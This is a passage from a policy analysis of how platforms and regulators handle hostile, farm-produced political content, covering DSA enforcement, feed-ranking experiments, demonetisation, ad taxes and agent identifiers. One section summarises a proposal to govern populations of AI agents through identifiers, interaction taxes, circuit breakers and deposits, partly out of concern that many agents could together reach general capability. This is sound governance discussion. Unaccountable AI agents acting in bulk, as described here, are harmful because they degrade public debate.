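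A case against Meta comes closer to the problem of many separate operators. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the European Commission accused the company of doing too little about millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which had billions of views in the EU. It said Meta had failed to adapt its systems to detect fake accounts that posted such advertisements in bulk, often automatically, and that the risk had remained largely unchanged over four annual assessments. The Commission did not need to show that the scammers were working together. However, the finding is provisional, and Meta can still reply. Fraud is also unlawful, while most hostile political posts are lawful, so it would be harder to show that a measure against those posts was proportionate.

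The European Commission has also begun to challenge how feeds adapt to their users. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (6 November 2026), it objected that TikTok recommends more of one kind of video the more a person interacts with it. The same feedback could lead someone towards more extreme politics, but the Commission was concerned about mental health and videos about sadness, isolation and body image.

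The European Commission's long-running case against TikTok does concern elections. In November 2024 the independent Călin Georgescu won the first round of Romania's presidential election, and the Constitutional Court annulled the result the following month. That December the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok's alleged failure to limit interference. According to a Commission spokesman cited in Agerpres' *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (2026), the case was still open almost two years later, and evidence from other European elections was being added. Romanian authorities had reported massive disinformation campaigns amplified by bots, so even a decision against TikTok might settle only what platforms must do about deliberate manipulation.

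### What remains untested

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have issued a final decision on whether ordinary engagement-based ranking harms civic discourse. It would first have to define harm. A feed that shows people more angry posts may also inform them about a real scandal, and the DSA does not specify how much hostility is too much. The experiments described earlier could help, but most tested individual users, so they missed any effect on what creators write.

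The first evidence of these effects comes from the platforms' own risk assessments. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, a civil-society review of those assessments, examines whether the companies describe risks to civic discourse as structural or as misuse. A company that looks only for misuse will report on fake accounts and foreign campaigns, but can leave out possible side effects of its own design, such as ranking that rewards hostility even when everyone follows the rules. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, sees the Temu fine and a preliminary finding on children's use of Meta's platforms as signs that the Commission now expects companies to consider outside research.

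There is less progress on the money that advertisers unknowingly send to farms. The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) concludes that advertisers still lack the information they need to avoid funding publishers of disinformation. It also finds that the DSA has not yet made clear whether large platforms' advertising safeguards work.

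DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* calls the DSA's record in the Romanian, German and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025 "sobering". Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, raises a related doubt about the Commission's investigation into sexualised images of children made with X's chatbot. If the DSA cannot deal with such clearly illegal material, it is unlikely to do better with contested political speech.

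The European Commission is revising its election guidelines to cover safer recommender systems and generative AI. The consultation ran until 23 November 2026, according to *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*. The Commission can use the guidelines to tell platforms which measures it expects, but a court would still have to decide whether Article 35 of the Act requires a particular change to a feed.

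Brazil has tried a more direct rule. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reports that during the presidential runoff in October 2026, the country's Superior Electoral Court ruled that algorithmic recommendation of candidates was illegal and ordered Meta not to limit the reach of candidates' posts without justification. Meta blamed technical failures and denied political bias. The ban on recommending candidates applies whatever the reason for the recommendation, so that dispute matters less. The ban would not stop a feed from recommending a content farm's attack on a candidate, unless the court also counted that as recommending the opponent.

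## Which remedies have been tested or proposed?

Researchers have tested new ways of ranking feeds on thousands of people and measured what creators do when a platform stops paying them. The support for advertising taxes, identifiers for AI agents and charges for polluting a debate is still mainly argument.

### Changing what the feed promotes

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. Their 9,386 American participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds between September 2024 and February 2025. A control group of 2,729 kept the platforms' own rankings, and everyone else got one of these:

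- *Constructive first* moved up posts and comments that software rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Constructive first, toxic last* also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on groups.
- *Challenging stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that contradict political stereotypes, such as a liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
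- *Approval from both sides* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
- *Added news* inserted posts from 95 news outlets, up to 15% of the feed.

The table shows differences from the control group. Polarisation and user experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

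| Ranking | Affective polarisation | User experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive first | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Constructive first, toxic last | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Approval from both sides | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Added news | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
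| All five together | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

The polarisation index combines the feeling thermometers with questions about having friends from each party. The gap between the parties on the thermometers alone fell by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues compare this to two and a half years of the long-term rise in the United States, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 3 degrees to no change. The result for the full index is statistically clearer, though it would not remain significant under the strictest correction for testing ten outcomes.

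The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. Even the ranking that added news did not leave people better informed. Participants' trust in other people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

The changes in time were small in minutes because participants spent only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit on the computers in the study. Time fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by about 11% on X. The paper's subtitle refers to less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", which is true only of X. Meta would have a commercial reason to refuse such a change, while X might profit from it.

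People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the rankings that challenged stereotypes or added news, both of which put posts from unfamiliar accounts into the feed. Moving toxic posts down reduced polarisation without significantly worsening people's experience, so it looks like the best compromise of the five rankings.

The sample leaned left, with 62% Democrats or people close to the party. The extension worked only on computers, although most social media use happens on phones. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, but dropout rates were similar in all groups.

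Stray and colleagues expect that the effect would be larger if a platform changed the feed for everyone, because creators would then have a reason to write more constructively. An experiment on individual users cannot test this. But creators might just learn to imitate whatever the software counts as compassion.

A more basic objection is that somebody has to decide what counts as constructive. A ranking that pushes down moral outrage may also push down justified protest against police violence. The ranking based on approval from both sides relied on a language model's scores, which the researchers did not systematically check. The added news came from outlets that two rating organisations listed as highly reliable, which would exclude a new local paper that neither had rated.

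Stray and colleagues reply that they want to make conflict constructive, not remove it. Engagement-based ranking already favours some political posts over others, so keeping it is not a neutral choice. A platform could let users choose their own ranking, but few might do so, since most people in the study by Gauthier and colleagues were using X's default feed when they joined it.

### Cutting off the money

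YouTube has twice stopped paying large numbers of creators, which let researchers study how those creators responded. In 2017 companies withdrew their advertising after it appeared beside hate speech, and YouTube tightened its rules on which videos could earn money. Rasskazova (2026), in *Content demonetisation and creators' participation*, found that the affected creators then uploaded 10% fewer videos a week. In the sample, 3.3% of creators became inactive between March and October 2017.

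In early 2018 YouTube stopped paying channels that had fewer than 1,000 subscribers or fewer than 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year. Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh (2023), in *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply*, compared German channels just below the subscriber minimum with channels just above it. Those that lost their payments uploaded less often, and their videos became less varied and lower in quality.

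The lost income can hardly explain this, since YouTube said that 99% of the affected channels had been earning less than $100 a year. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues think that losing YouTube partner status also discouraged creators. A content farm's owner presumably cares less about status and more about income than these creators did, so the results are a poor guide to how a farm would respond. It might close or immediately open another channel. Neither study measured political content.

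Most of the channels that lost payments in 2018 had done nothing wrong but were too small to qualify. A minimum size barely affects a content farm with millions of views, but it takes income from a beginner who reports on a town council.

Rules aimed at particular accounts are fairer, but platforms have to enforce them. According to EMARKETER's *Meta monetization checks keep flowing to pages that break its rules*, Facebook paid nearly $3 billion to about 16.2 million accounts in 2025, an average of about $185 each. The research group What To Fix examined 290 pages that one of Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged at least ten times. It found that some accounts received as many as 30 "false" ratings before Meta paused their payments, and that Meta invited accounts with as many as 464 fact-checks to join its payment programme, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Report*.

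The penalties were also short. Euronews' *Banned but still paid* (2026) reports that 84% of the accounts Meta did suspend or stop paying later regained access to payments, and that more than half of the restricted accounts did so within a month. A page that loses one month's payments a year gives up about 8% of its income, which for many farms would be an ordinary business expense.

*Characterizing Alternative Monetization Strategies on YouTube* (2022) warns that creators whom YouTube refuses to pay may still have a financial incentive to make hateful or false videos, because they can collect money directly from viewers. Tubefilter's *Study* (2022) reports that channels with "problematic" content were 12% more likely to use such methods. ZEW's *Threat of Falling Revenues Drives YouTubers towards Patreon* describes how, after the 2017 changes, many creators turned to Patreon, where fans pay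 a subscription, and toxicity rose.

This way out suits a commentator with devoted fans better than a content farm. Few people would pay a monthly subscription to an invented newsreader whose video they happened to see once. A farm is more likely to send its readers to a website with advertisements, as the Vietnamese and Cambodian networks did. To stop that, the companies that run advertising exchanges would have to cut off the websites too. But Meta and Google have withdrawn from the parts of the EU's disinformation code that deal with such payments, and X has left the code altogether, according to Science Feedback's *Online misinformation pays. Why?*

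Stricter rules can also backfire, as in the model by Immorlica and colleagues, where making tricks more expensive could lower quality. The ghost-creator network may be an example. If it hired actors to avoid YouTube's AI labels, as Riddance believes, the labeling rule made its videos more expensive but no more accurate.

Journalists have a different complaint, which PPC Land states in the title of *YouTube's demonetization system silences journalism while fraud thrives*. The usual reply is that a video without advertising stays online, so its author can still speak, but this does little for a small newsroom that depends on the lost income. According to Roya News' *“X” to cut payouts for accounts relying on misleading content* (2026), X has tried the milder measure of reducing payments for clickbait and mass-reposted news instead of ending them.

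### Taxing advertising

Some economists have proposed taxing digital advertising to change platforms' incentives. In 2019 Paul Romer proposed a progressive tax on income from targeted digital advertising, to encourage companies to sell subscriptions instead. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson proposed a flat 50% tax on a company's digital advertising income above $500 million a year. Maryland adopted a digital advertising tax in 2021 with much lower rates, from 2.5% to 10%.

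A tax on advertising revenue would not make a hostile feed less profitable than a calm one. Suppose a platform earns $10 per user from a feed that promotes hostile posts and $9 from a calmer one. After a 50% tax it keeps $5 or $4.50, so the hostile feed still earns more. But if the platform could earn $7 from an untaxed subscription, the tax would make subscriptions the most profitable choice. The tax works only if enough people are willing to pay for social media, and those who can't afford to might be left with feeds that still depend on advertising.

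A more precise approach would be a *Pigouvian tax*, a charge equal to the harm that an activity does to outsiders. For example, a factory might pay for each tonne of smoke it emits. For political effects, nobody knows how much to charge, and people disagree about which changes are harms. Researchers can use experiments to estimate that a ranking changes the gap between the parties by 1.5 degrees, but not to put a dollar value on each degree.

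Shared harms make the calculation even harder. In the earlier example of 700 content farms, no single farm made the difference, so a tax on the harm each farm adds would be zero for all of them.

A flat tax like Acemoglu and Johnson's avoids this problem because it does not price particular messages. It also gives the government no say over which opinions cost more, and its $500 million threshold exempts small publishers. However, platforms may pass part of the tax on to the shops that advertise with them.

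### Linking agents to the people behind them

Many proposals would link each AI agent to a person or company that can be held accountable for it. The obvious way is to show the owner's name to every service the agent uses, but this exposes people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe a Chinese system that tries to avoid this. They work for organisations involved in building or running it.

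The system divides the information between two government bodies:

1. The owner proves their identity once, with a facial check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security.
2. The ministry sends a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center, a separate government institution.
3. The Center links this number to the owner's agents and gives each agent a digital credential.
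4. When a service requires it, the agent uses the credential to prove that a verified person is behind it. The service keeps a record but does not learn who the person is.

To identify an owner, a legal authority must first get the reference number from the Center and then the name from the ministry. A thief who broke into only one of the two databases could not match agents to names.

However, the Chinese state can compel both bodies, and no technical barrier would stop it from doing so improperly. The system does not notify the owner, and the Center can block a person's agents at the request of authorised agencies. He and colleagues acknowledge all this and conclude that such a system is defensible only where the authority that traces people is under credible control. They do not judge whether China meets that condition. Requiring several independent key-holders to cooperate would make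 the system more resistant to abuse, but someone would still have to appoint the key-holders.

A content farm could also evade the system by paying a stranger to register its agents, because a person can register any number of agents after one identity check. Chinese law does not currently require registration. He et al. wrote before the public launch, due in the third quarter of 2026, so they had no data on use or misuse.

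Identifiers would help most in finding the person behind a fraud. They would do less about an aggregate effect, because a debate can turn hostile even if all the owners are known. They could at least show whether 700 farms belong to 700 people or to seven. In the Chinese design, though, a platform would see 700 separate agents, and only the Center could tell which of them shared an owner. Giving each platform its own code number for every owner could solve this. The platform could then count each owner's agents without learning any names, and two platforms could not match their records by code number.

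### Limits and charges for agents

The effect of a posting limit depends on whether it applies to each page or each owner. On its busiest day, the Vietnamese network published 3,919 posts on 340 pages, or fewer than 12 per page. A limit of 20 posts a day per page would hardly have affected it, while a real newspaper could easily exceed that limit. If the network had a single owner, a limit of 20 per owner would have stopped more than 99% of that day's posts, but newspapers would need an exemption, and someone would have to decide what counts as a newspaper.

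Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose rules for whole populations of agents. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, are mainly concerned that many limited agents could together become as capable as an artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any task people routinely do. Their proposal is a controlled market, separated from the open internet, in which agents trade and work with one another. Some of its rules could also apply to political side effects:

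- Every agent has an identifier that leads to a legal owner, including agents that other agents create.
- Agents pay a tiny tax each time they interact, which discourages mass messaging.
- Agents that fill a shared database with repetitive material pay more to add to it.
- Automatic "circuit breakers" slow down or stop agents when activity rises dangerously fast.
- Agents leave a deposit before they take on important tasks, and lose it if they act maliciously or negligently.

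Nobody has tested these rules on political discussion, and some would work badly there. A tax of one cent per message would make spam unprofitable for a spammer who sends 100,000 messages to make $50, since the spammer would owe $1,000. But it would barely affect the earnings of a TikTok farm that makes $15 or more per video. The deposit would not prevent effects that many agents produce together, since each agent might follow every rule and get its money back.

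The charge for repetition comes closest to pricing an externality. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, an agent pays a high fee if its text is 95% redundant with existing entries, and a low fee if it adds something new that others can verify. On a news feed, this fee would make it expensive for 700 farms to publish the same attack. But it would also penalise newspapers that report the same event and citizens who repeat a slogan to show how many of them agree. Unless someone checked the facts first, it would also reward fabrication, because a false report of a curfew would count as original.

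Tomašev and colleagues recognise some of these problems, noting that repetition is sometimes useful and that taxes on interactions have their own risks. They also worry that careful agents will lose business to careless ones, because safety checks take time and money. They propose a safety certificate that customers would pay extra for. This could work for a company that hires an agent to handle its accounts, but it is less suited to people scrolling through free videos, because they aren't choosing a supplier.

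The controlled market is the hardest part to transfer, because political discussion happens on the open internet. A large platform could impose similar rules on its own site, but this would give the company even more power over public debate. Tomašev and colleagues want independent human overseers. Publishing the rules and allowing appeals might also limit that power.

### Measuring the whole population

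If every agent complies with the rules, inspecting them one by one will find nothing wrong. A monitor of the whole population would follow a topic, such as immigration, and measure the agents' combined effect on it. It could record what share of the posts comes from automated or paid accounts, how many views those posts get, how hostile they are and how much they earn. If hostile posts were 15% of the posts on a topic but received 40% of the views and 60% of the payments, the platform would be rewarding hostility even if no post broke a rule.

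The European misinformation survey led by Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, already does something similar. One of its measures, the "misinformation premium", compares the engagement of misinformation accounts with that of credible ones, relative to audience size. According to Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), accounts on X that repeatedly post misinformation get about ten times as much engagement as credible ones by this measure, up from about four times in the first measurement. On YouTube the premium rose from about 8.5 to about 11.

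Vincent and Crisan (2026) argue in *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* that the two measurements are consistent enough to reflect lasting features of the platforms rather than short-term noise. But X's premium more than doubled between them, so either X changed a great deal or the figure for X is imprecise. The premium also does not isolate the effect of commercial agents, because people who believe what they post can earn it too, and because accurate posts written only to make people angry do not count as misinformation.

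A monitor becomes more dangerous if it can act on its own findings. A sudden flood of hostile posts about a minister may come from content farms, or from real people angry that the minister was caught taking bribes. As with bot detection, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. If farms had flooded ten of 1,000 topics, a monitor that was right 95% of the time would flag nine or ten of those and about 50 others. An automatic circuit breaker would then mostly interrupt genuine public arguments.

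If the monitor published only totals, it would not need anyone's name, and people could examine a flagged topic before a platform changed its payments or ranking. Outside researchers would still need the platforms' records of views and payments, because a count of public posts shows only what the agents produced.
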